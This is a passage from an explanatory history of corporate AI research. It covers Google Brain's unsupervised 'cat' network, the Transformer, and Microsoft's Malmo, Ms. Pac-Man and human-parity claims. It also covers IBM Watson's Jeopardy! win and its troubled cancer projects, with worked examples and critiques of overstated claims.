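Brain became famous in June 2012 for a network that had learned to respond to cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato et al., 2011) describes the network, which had nine layers and a billion adjustable connections, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time. Le and colleagues trained it on one still image from each of 10 million YouTube videos, shrunk to 200 by 200 pixels. The training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor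 cores each.

The training images had no labels. The network instead had to turn each image into a set of features and then rebuild the image from them. Each of its three main stages tried to make this quantity small:

$$\sum_i \left( \lVert W_2 W_1^{\top} x_i - x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^{\top} x_i)^2} \right)$$

Here xᵢ is what the stage receives from image i, W₁ converts it into features, and W₂ converts the features back. The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, which are sorted into small groups H, with λ setting the size of the penalty and ε a small constant. If two features respond to an image with strengths 3 and 4, their penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 in the same group but 3 + 4 = 7 in separate groups. Training therefore pushes features that respond to similar things into the same group, and the group's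 combined output stays fairly steady when, for example, a face moves or tilts a little.

The trained network's units were unlabelled, so the researchers had to search for one that responded to cats. They collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and tried 20 cut-off values per unit to see which best separated the cats from the rest. They did the same for human faces and bodies.

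| Percentage of pictures sorted correctly | Human faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.8% | 76.7% |

Choosing the best unit and cut-off on the same pictures used for scoring inflates the measured accuracy, but the untrained network was scored the same way and barely beat always giving the same answer. When Le and colleagues removed images containing human faces from the training set, the best face unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the network had learned about faces from the videos. The cat unit detected cats weakly, with accuracy only ten percentage points above that of never answering "cat". The ghostly cat face that newspapers printed was the image the researchers calculated would activate this unit most.

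The researchers then tested the network on ImageNet. They first trained it further without labels, adding ImageNet pictures, and then adjusted the whole network using labelled examples. It correctly classified 15.8% of pictures into about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the previous best system, a relative improvement of 70%. A network of the same design that skipped the unlabelled stage reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the gain did not come from unlabelled training. On an older version of the test with 10,000 categories, the unlabelled stage accounted for the entire gain.

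Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, described the network in the New York Times as "a simulation of the human brain" that Google had turned loose on the internet. He reported that it roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems, but didn't mention that it still got 84% of the pictures wrong. The headline mistakenly described 16,000 processor cores as 16,000 computers, as did Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*.

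Google encouraged comparisons with the brain. Its announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), asked readers to imagine a "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week. Dean told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", although the unit that detected cats was wrong on about a quarter of the test pictures. Ng, also quoted by Markoff, was more careful. He called the comparison between the network's connections and synapses "loose and frankly awful" and suspected that nobody had the right algorithm yet. According to the paper, the human visual cortex is a million times larger than the network. Corrado's later slides, *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, described Brain as "Not a neural simulation project".

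The Toronto network that won the ImageNet competition a few months later was trained on labelled pictures, and image recognition mostly relied on labelled data for years afterwards. Learning from unlabelled data later had its greatest success with text.

### The Transformer

Brain's next big problem was translation. Quoc Le, who had led the cat experiment as the group's first intern, helped show in 2014 that a neural network could translate, but according to Lewis-Kraus his network did badly on sentences longer than about seven words. In 2016, Google rebuilt Translate around neural networks in nine months, which improved it roughly as much as the old system had improved in its ten years.

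The leading networks were recurrent, like the LSTM in Facebook's bAbI tests. They must finish processing each word before starting the next, so a computer that can do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time idle. Information from an early word also has to pass through many steps to influence a late one. Some recurrent networks had an extra mechanism called attention, which let them look back at particular words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which kept attention but removed recurrence.

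In a Transformer, each word starts as a list of numbers, from which the network calculates three further lists called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, a word's query represents what it is looking for, its key what it offers to other words, and its value the information it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

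$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where dₖ is the length of each key, 64 in the main version. Take the three words "river bank flooded". To update "bank", the network multiplies its query by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Suppose the totals are 16 for "river", 8 for "bank" itself and 8 for "flooded". Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 1 and 1. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 100%, in this case about 58%, 21% and 21%. The attention step then gives "bank" a mixture of the three values in those proportions, so it now carries a good deal of information from "river". In "savings bank closed" it would start with the same numbers and end up with different ones.

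The network updates "river" and "flooded" at the same time, and it can use information from any word to update any other in a single step. It repeats this process through six layers, each with eight separate attention calculations, so one calculation can track grammar, for example, while another links a pronoun to its noun. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds a pattern of numbers marking each word's position. When translating, it uses the whole original sentence and the words it has already produced.

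Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translating a standard set of English sentences into German. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined. The Transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using about 30% as much computation as those networks. A smaller version trained in 12 hours with about 4% as much and still scored 27.3. The design also worked well for analysing English grammar. The researchers planned to try it on images, audio and video, but they didn't discuss general intelligence.

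### One model for eight tasks

Also in June 2017, seven of the eight people who wrote the Transformer paper published a much more obviously general project. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) asked whether one network could learn tasks as different as image recognition and translation. They trained a single network, the MultiModel, to label ImageNet pictures, write captions, transcribe speech, analyse grammar, and translate English to and from German and French.

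Small converters turned pictures, sound and text into a common form, and one large shared network did most of the computation. A command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" specified the kind of output. The shared network combined pattern detectors from image recognition with attention and a large pool of small "expert" networks. It used only four of these experts for any given input.

| Accuracy on pieces of the answer | Trained on all eight tasks | Trained on one task |
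|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech | 41% | 23% |
| English grammar | 98% | 97% |

Joint training helped most where data was scarce. The network analysed the grammar of 14.5% of sentences without a mistake after training on all eight tasks, up from 11.7% after training on grammar alone. Adding only ImageNet pictures to the grammar training raised the share to 12.7%. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that even tasks this different share some basic computations. That may be right, but the eight-task network had 240 experts and the single-task networks had 60, so some of the gain may have come from its size.

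Specialised systems still clearly outperformed the MultiModel. With five guesses per picture, it found the right ImageNet label 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. In translation, it scored 21.2 BLEU from English to German and 30.5 from English to French, where the best systems scored 26.0 and 40.5. The researchers had spent little time on tuning and expected the gap to shrink with more of it. Still, the MultiModel was a general system on a small scale, because one set of weights handled pictures, sound and text.

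### Whether the stated goal mattered

The Transformer proved far more important to general AI than the MultiModel, although its inventors were only trying to translate better and with less computation. Google DeepMind says the Transformer underpins almost all large language models. It also credits Brain with the invention, which slightly overstates Brain's role, because Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with attention, is listed on the paper under Google Research.

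Google was well placed to develop the idea. Translation offered millions of example sentences, an agreed score and a product with 500 million users, and networks that were slow to train or lost track of distant words were at a disadvantage. Google had argued on Brain's mission page that hard applications sharpen research questions, and this is a clear example. A design that makes full use of parallel hardware is useful for any task with enough data, whatever its inventors intended. Brain had also believed since the cat experiment that bigger networks would do better.

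But it was partly luck, in that nobody seems to have known how much would follow. In Briefly's *What is the future of intelligence?*, a researcher whose Google team built the next-word predictor for Android keyboards in the 2010s recalls expecting general intelligence to need "some fundamentally new scientific insight", probably from neuroscience. Brain also published hundreds of papers, and it is easy to read foresight into the one that changed the field.

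Brain's case shows that a group can make a decisive contribution to general AI without declaring it as a goal, but it is poor evidence that goals make no difference. Ng, Pichai and the MultiModel team were all interested in generality, so Brain was never a purely practical group. And it was OpenAI, which had promised to build AGI, that trained a Transformer on ordinary web text and found that the result, GPT-2, could attempt many tasks. OpenAI's goal probably gave it more reason to look for this ability.

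### The merger with DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a Transformer, less than five months earlier.

The new unit adopted DeepMind's ambition. Pichai and Hassabis recount in *Google DeepMind* that Pichai told staff it would ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI". Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that AI, and ultimately AGI, could drive one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history. Google DeepMind still says much the same on its website, where it also hopes to "improve billions of people's lives", a phrase close to Brain's old mission.

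In August 2026 Hassabis became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and handed the daily running of the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on DQN. In a message to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis described AGI as "close at hand". Google announced at the same time that Dean was leaving. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research and scientific discovery.

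## Microsoft: Minecraft agents and claims of human parity

In July 2017, a month after Google's researchers published the MultiModel, Microsoft announced a laboratory whose aims included general AI. Microsoft Research AI brought together more than 100 scientists from different branches of AI at the company's headquarters in Redmond. According to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Chases General AI with New Research Group* (2017), the laboratory aimed to study the principles of intelligence, including human intelligence, and use them to develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence".

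Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research labs, wanted a single system that could handle a wide range of problems. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) gives the example of one that could plan a drive through a city, reduce your income tax bill and understand sarcasm. Such a system would be more general than DeepMind's DQN or AlphaZero. Horvitz thought AI researchers had split into specialities and rarely talked to people outside their own, and he hoped that putting them in one laboratory would help.

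In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2017) described more modest goals. It wanted programs that had some common sense and could apply what they knew about one task to another, and it wanted to get research into its products faster. The new laboratory was a small part of a division of about 7,500 people, and its 13 listed projects included medical text and flying robots. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) counted the laboratory as an AGI project but noted that much of its work was not specifically about AGI. Microsoft's largest commitment to AGI in the decade was its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019.

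### Project Malmo

Microsoft's most direct work on general AI began before the laboratory opened. Katja Hofmann, a researcher at the company's laboratory in Cambridge, England, was frustrated by how simple the games used to test AI were. Her team built Project Malmo, which lets a learning program control a character in Minecraft, a game Microsoft has owned since 2014. Players explore a world made of blocks, which they can dig up, turn into tools and build with.

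Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, named AGI as the reason for the project. They argued that AGI researchers needed a place to develop flexible agents that learn many different tasks in a complex world. In Minecraft, the same character with the same controls can do tasks as simple as walking to a treasure and as hard as constructing a building with teammates. Researchers can also add challenges as their agents improve.

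Microsoft's *Project Malmo* describes five scientists in New York who, in 2016, were spending their days training a Minecraft agent to climb a hill, one of the first tasks. The agent started with no information about its goal. It had to learn from small rewards that going uphill mattered and daylight did not, and it regularly fell into rivers and lava on the way.

Microsoft released Malmo to the public that July. Linn (2016), in *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*, reports that agents could learn tasks such as navigating mazes, building with blocks and making a table or a sword. The new version also let agents exchange messages with each other and with people. Researchers could run Minecraft faster than normal speed, which was not possible with the games in OpenAI's Universe. José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in AI evaluation who had tried Malmo early, was pleased that researchers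 could at last compare their systems in the same setting. He also thought Minecraft was "very close to the real world in many ways". The comparison is generous, since Minecraft's world is made of cubes, but Minecraft does resemble the real world in having no single fixed goal.

However, Malmo did not require researchers to train one agent on many tasks. The contests built on it came closer to requiring this. *A Game AI Competition to foster Collaborative AI research and development*, a 2020 paper, describes Microsoft's Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge, which used a version of the stag hunt. In this classic problem, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can settle for a smaller prize alone, so each has to judge what the other will do. Agents had to score well with a range of partners.

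*The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019) describes a later contest with three games: chasing an animal, racing a rival team to build a structure, and hunting for treasure underground. An agent had to do well in several games to advance. This was a reasonable test of breadth, though still far short of Horvitz's tax-saving navigator.

### The perfect score at Ms. Pac-Man

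Maluuba, a Montreal company that Microsoft bought in January 2017, worked on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. DQN had scored only 2,311 points, or 13% on the human-normalised scale. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) attributed the low score to having one network estimate the combined value of more than 150 objects, in a game with up to 10⁷⁷ possible situations.

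They divided the reward instead. Each pellet, ghost and fruit had its own small learner, about 160 for each maze, which considered only that object. For every possible move a, the learner for object k supplied a number q between 0 and 1, which was higher if the move would bring Ms. Pac-Man to the object sooner. The program multiplied this by the object's value w and added up the results:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(s,a)$$

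A pellet was worth 10 points and contact with a ghost −1,000. Suppose going left gives a q of 0.9 for a nearby pellet and 0.02 for a ghost, while going right gives 0.5 for another pellet and 0.001 for the ghost. Left is then worth 9 − 20 = −11 and right 5 − 1 = 4, so Ms. Pac-Man turns right. Each learner faced about a thousand situations, few enough to keep in a table, so this part of the system needed no deep network. The final version also rescaled the points, because the program otherwise avoided ghosts so strongly that it failed to finish levels.

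| Ms. Pac-Man score | Usual fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human tester | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Maluuba's program | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The program had a good deal of help. DQN worked from pixels, but Maluuba's software identified the position of every object and distinguished dangerous ghosts from edible ones. Its designers also chose how to split the reward and how heavily to weigh the danger from ghosts. When Van Seijen and colleagues gave the same object positions to A3C, DeepMind's successor to DQN, A3C's score hardly changed, so the positions alone were not enough to produce the gain. But A3C did not get the rest of the help, and the experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the learning method and how much from the designers' choices.

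The score that made the news was 999,990, the highest the game can show before it returns to zero. It came from an additional component that recorded the program's moves whenever it finished a level without losing a life, and repeated them the next time it reached that level. This works because the Atari game always starts the same way. Van Seijen and colleagues wrote that they were exploiting a weakness of the test and that the component "does not generalise".

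Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* credits the maximum score to the new technique near the top. It mentions only later that the score also took "a simplified version of executive memory", and it doesn't explain that this meant replaying old moves, so readers could easily miss the point. Without the memory, the program still beat the human tester by a wide margin, but the best recorded human score was 266,330, more than ten times what the program achieved by learning alone.

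### Speech: which humans?

Microsoft's best-known claims in these years were about human parity, meaning that a system's measured error or quality equals that of people on a particular test. The first concerned telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), used two sets of recordings. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a topic someone has given them, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The usual measure is the word error rate:

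$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number actually spoken. If someone says "I think it was fine" and the transcript reads "think it is fine yeah", there is one error of each kind in five words, for a rate of 60%.

To measure the human error rate, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly work of its usual transcription company without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording, and a second corrected the transcript.

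| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2017 | 5.1% | Not reported |

On Switchboard the system's lead was about 21 words out of 21,400, so "parity" was the right word if the human error rate was accurate. IBM doubted that rate. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three people transcribe the recordings independently, listening several times, and a fourth check their work. All three did better than Microsoft's transcribers, and much better on CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers had left out 6.5% of the words, perhaps because they were paid to work quickly.

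IBM competed with Microsoft and had an interest in the answer, but its measurements also meant that its own system had not reached parity. Saon and colleagues thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the data laboratories use for training, so a system may already have been trained on their voices.

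Later in 2017 Microsoft reduced its Switchboard error rate to 5.1%, matching IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) accepted that human accuracy varies with how hard people try, and left CallHome for future work. The improved system therefore matched careful transcribers on Switchboard, the easier set of recordings, but nobody had shown parity with them on CallHome, where IBM had found a wide gap.

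Microsoft's announcements were broader. In October 2016, when the system's error rate was still 5.9%, the company said a computer could now recognise the words in a conversation as well as a person would. Its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, called this "an historic achievement". *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, agreed that it was an impressive milestone but noted that harder tasks remained and that some errors matter more than others. Recognising words is also a narrow skill. Three months before the announcement, Hofmann had told Linn that speech systems find statistical patterns without understanding what the words mean.

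### Reading: answers in the passage

When Microsoft launched its new laboratory, it gave machine reading as an example of work that needed several branches of AI, and suggested that such systems could help doctors find facts in thousands of documents. The leading test was SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a run of words in the passage, so a program only has to choose where the answer starts and ends, which requires less understanding than the term "reading comprehension" suggests.

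SQuAD has two scores. Exact match counts the answers that are identical to one a person gave. The other, F1, gives credit for overlap. If the accepted answer is "10th century" and a program answers "early 10th century", two of its three words are right and it has found both of the words it needed. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

while its exact match is zero. In January 2018, a system from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory scored 82.65% on exact match, just above the human figure of 82.30%. The Chinese company Alibaba passed the human figure the same week with 82.44%. On F1, people still led by 91.2% to Microsoft's 88.5%.

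Even the lead on exact match is weak evidence of reading ability. The human figure came from comparing one paid online worker's answer with other workers' answers to the same question, so a person who wrote "in 1066" where the others wrote "1066" was marked wrong. Programs could learn the workers' habits from tens of thousands of training examples. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had also shown that such programs were fragile in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it, and the average F1 of sixteen earlier systems fell from 75% to 36%.

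Microsoft's researchers had described an earlier version of the system in 2017 and claimed only that it led the rankings. The comparison with people came from the company's announcement, headlined *Microsoft creates AI that can read a document and answer questions about it as well as a person*. In the same announcement, Ming Zhou of the Beijing laboratory correctly contradicted the headline, cautioning that people were still much better at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. In June 2018, Stanford released a version of SQuAD with more than 50,000 questions that the passages do not answer. A strong system that had an F1 of 86% on the old questions scored only 66% on the new set.

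### Translation: sentences and documents

Microsoft made its most carefully argued claim of human parity in March 2018. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hany Hassan and colleagues combined several networks based on Google's Transformer and tested them on about 2,000 sentences from an annual translation contest. Bilingual raters saw each Chinese sentence with an English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, and their system met that definition.

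A definition like this makes the choice of raters and material very important, because a test that doesn't detect differences well will tend to show parity. The raters judged each sentence by itself, so they could not see some mistakes. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence. Suppose an article introduces a manager, Ms Li, and the next sentence reads, word for word, "said will resign next month". A rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to mark down the translation "He said he would resign next month", but anyone reading the article will see that "he" is wrong.

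Names cause a similar problem. Imagine that a company's name occurs in five sentences and has two equally good English translations. A system that translates each sentence separately and picks either version at random will use the same one throughout only

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

of the time. Raters could give all five sentences full marks, yet in fifteen articles out of sixteen the reader would meet what looks like two companies.

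Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested whether this mattered in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They showed professional translators Microsoft's output next to a human translation and asked which was better, first for single sentences and then for whole documents.

| Which translation raters preferred | Machine | No preference | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
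| Meaning, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of English, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals judged meaning from single sentences, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, which supports Microsoft's finding. They preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. They also preferred the English of the human translation in both conditions, a question Hassan and colleagues had not asked their raters separately.

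Antonio Toral and colleagues identified another problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). Half of the test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the contest, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. Toral and colleagues found that the human translators did better than the machine on sentences originally written in Chinese, but found no significant difference on those originally written in English. Among the evaluators, professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling the human translations from the machine's.

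This time the main problem was the test rather than the publicity. Microsoft's announcement called the result a "historic milestone", but its opening sentence limited the claim to sentences from Chinese news articles, much as the paper did. The test followed common practice in the field, and Microsoft published its translations and its raters' scores, which made the claim much easier for others to check. In 2019 the contest's organisers stopped using source texts that were themselves translations, and began letting raters judge sentences in the context of the whole document.

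## IBM: Watson, Project Debater and "cognitive computing"

IBM, which disputed Microsoft's first claim of parity in speech recognition, had long pitted its machines against people. In 2011, fourteen years after Deep Blue's chess victory, its question-answering system Watson beat the two most successful champions of Jeopardy!, an American television quiz show.

IBM called its work "cognitive computing", meaning systems that learn from large amounts of data, communicate in ordinary language and help people make decisions. It did not claim to be building AGI. Later in the decade, its research leaders divided AI into narrow, broad and general. They aimed for broad AI, which can carry what it learns in one field into others, and thought general AI was decades away. In IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, says that the goal "is not to model the human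 brain" but to build a computer that is better at understanding and using ordinary language. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, later set out to model the brain.

IBM's advertising was more ambitious. According to ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* (2017), the company marketed Watson as a multidisciplinary AI that could handle a range of information problems. It also gave the Watson name to services that forecast the weather and analysed satellite images, which need quite different techniques from those used to answer quiz questions. A customer could easily have concluded that one system had learned all these fields.

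### Why a quiz show

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that IBM wanted a challenge with the popular appeal of Deep Blue that would also help its business, since companies often need precise answers from huge collections of documents. IBM chose *Jeopardy!*, in which three contestants compete to buzz in and respond to clues, winning a clue's value if they are right and losing it if they are wrong.

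The quiz also covered a wide range of topics. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the kind of thing the contestant had to name, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Engineers could not prepare a database for every topic, and Watson could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2% of clues.

A contestant who is unsure can stay silent, so during development IBM measured both the percentage of clues the system answered and its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. Suppose a program has the right answer to 40 clues out of 100 and responds to the 50 with the highest confidence scores. If the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, 40 of the 50 responses are right, a precision of 80%. If the scores are unrelated to whether an answer is right, only about 20 are right, a precision of 40%.

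| | Clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's earlier system, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |
| Typical winning contestant | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

The comparison with people is rough because contestants could answer only when they beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas IBM tested Watson without rivals. Still, the table shows how much the system had improved, and its results come from thousands of clues that Watson had not seen before.

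### How Watson answered a clue

DeepQA, the software behind Watson, used more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and judging them. Ferrucci and colleagues give the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" as an example.

DeepQA first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for the part that the answer would replace, in this case "He". It also looked for words showing what kind of answer to expect, though "He" shows little except that the answer is probably a man. The software could try splitting more complicated clues into smaller questions.

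Next, Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for possible answers, since the rules did not allow it to use the internet. It usually collected several hundred candidates, and a quick check reduced them to about 100. The team kept the first list long because Watson could not answer correctly if the right answer was missing from it. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

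DeepQA then looked for evidence by searching again with each candidate's name added to the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs scored such evidence in different ways. One counted the words the clue and passage had in common, and another measured their longest similar stretches. Both gave Nixon and Ford nearly the same score. A third compared who did what to whom and scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, they ruled out Henry David Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

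Finally, DeepQA merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a confidence. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers. A simple model of this kind is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where xᵢ is a candidate's score from program i, wᵢ is the weight of that score and b is a constant. Suppose both Nixon and Ford score 0.9 on each of the first two programs, while Nixon scores 0.9 and Ford 0.1 on the third. If the weights are 1, 1 and 4 and b is −4, the confidence is about 80% for Nixon and 14% for Ford.

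Watson then had to decide whether to buzz. On a $1,000 clue, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600 on average, while one with a 14% chance loses $720. The break-even point is 50%, though Watson's decision also depended on the state of the game.

### The match and the Toronto error

An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. For the match, IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores, which cut the time to about three seconds. Ferrucci (2013) recalls watching the final round at IBM's laboratory in New York State on 14 January 2011, a month before it aired. Over two games Watson won $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

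The fairness of the contest depended partly on the buzzer. IEEE Spectrum reported that Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen, and pressed a real buzzer with a robotic finger after an electronic signal. IBM considered this fair, but champions know many of the same answers, so fast and consistent buzzing was probably a considerable advantage. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that a few games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions, so their tests on thousands of clues are better evidence than the match.

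Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, in a round where every contestant must respond. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The answer is Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????", and the question marks indicated its low confidence.

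Ferrucci explained afterwards that Watson gave category names little weight because they only weakly suggest the answer, according to Silicon UK's *Lessons Learnt As IBM’s Watson Wins At Jeopardy*. There are also several Torontos in the United States. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* adds that the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. The New Atlantis blamed Watson's inability to combine facts in stages, as a person might by listing a city's two largest airports and then checking where each name came from. These explanations are compatible, since Ferrucci's explains why Watson didn't rule out Toronto and The New Atlantis's explains why it didn't settle on Chicago.

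Watson lost only $947 of its $36,681 on the mistake. Contestants bet before they see the clue, so the small bet did not reflect Watson's confidence in its answer. The question marks are better evidence that its confidence estimate worked. In an ordinary round, Watson would probably not have buzzed in.

### From the quiz to cancer

IBM had some early evidence that DeepQA could move to a new task. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from TREC, a series of government-run tests for search systems. It answered about 35% correctly at first and over 60% after a few weeks of adaptation, more than systems built for those tests. This was a success for a general method, although TREC also asked short questions with factual answers.

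Medicine was much harder. In 2012 IBM and the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center began building an adviser that would use patients' records to suggest treatments and suitable clinical trials. University auditors later found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million. They also found that it had skirted the rules for awarding contracts, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that the hospital never put the system into use and that the system did not work with the hospital's new patient records. Forbes, quoted by Best Practice AI, reported that the project had switched from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and that planned trials at two other hospitals never happened.

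The auditors reviewed purchasing, so their report does not judge Watson itself. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, described the technical problems to the medical news site STAT, whose 2017 investigation appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read doctors' abbreviations, mistakes and differing writing styles. Watson also lacked data on enough patients to find new patterns. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer "is still not a very big number", she said.

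IBM also developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software marked treatments green (recommended), orange (possible alternative) or red (not recommended). An IBM sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

STAT found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The software did not learn which patients had lived longest. It searched the medical literature for articles to accompany its advice, but did not derive the advice from them, so the articles could be a poor match. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached their lymph nodes, supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had, and could not explain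 why.

### What agreement with doctors showed

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice matched that of doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement rates of 93% for breast cancer and 81% for colon cancer with a panel of specialists at one hospital group in India. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies with rates from 23% to 96%. A Danish hospital decided not to buy the product after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases.

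Disagreement between Watson and doctors did not always mean the software was wrong. Doctors in different countries follow different guidelines, and some patients cannot afford the recommended drugs. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

High agreement is also weak evidence of benefit. If Watson always gave the same advice as a hospital's specialists, it might save them time, but their patients would receive the same treatments as before. The way researchers counted agreement could also raise the figures. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies and counted a match if Watson had either recommended the doctors' choice or marked it "for consideration". If Watson recommended one of four possible treatments and marked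 two others "for consideration", a doctor who picked at random would agree with it 75% of the time.

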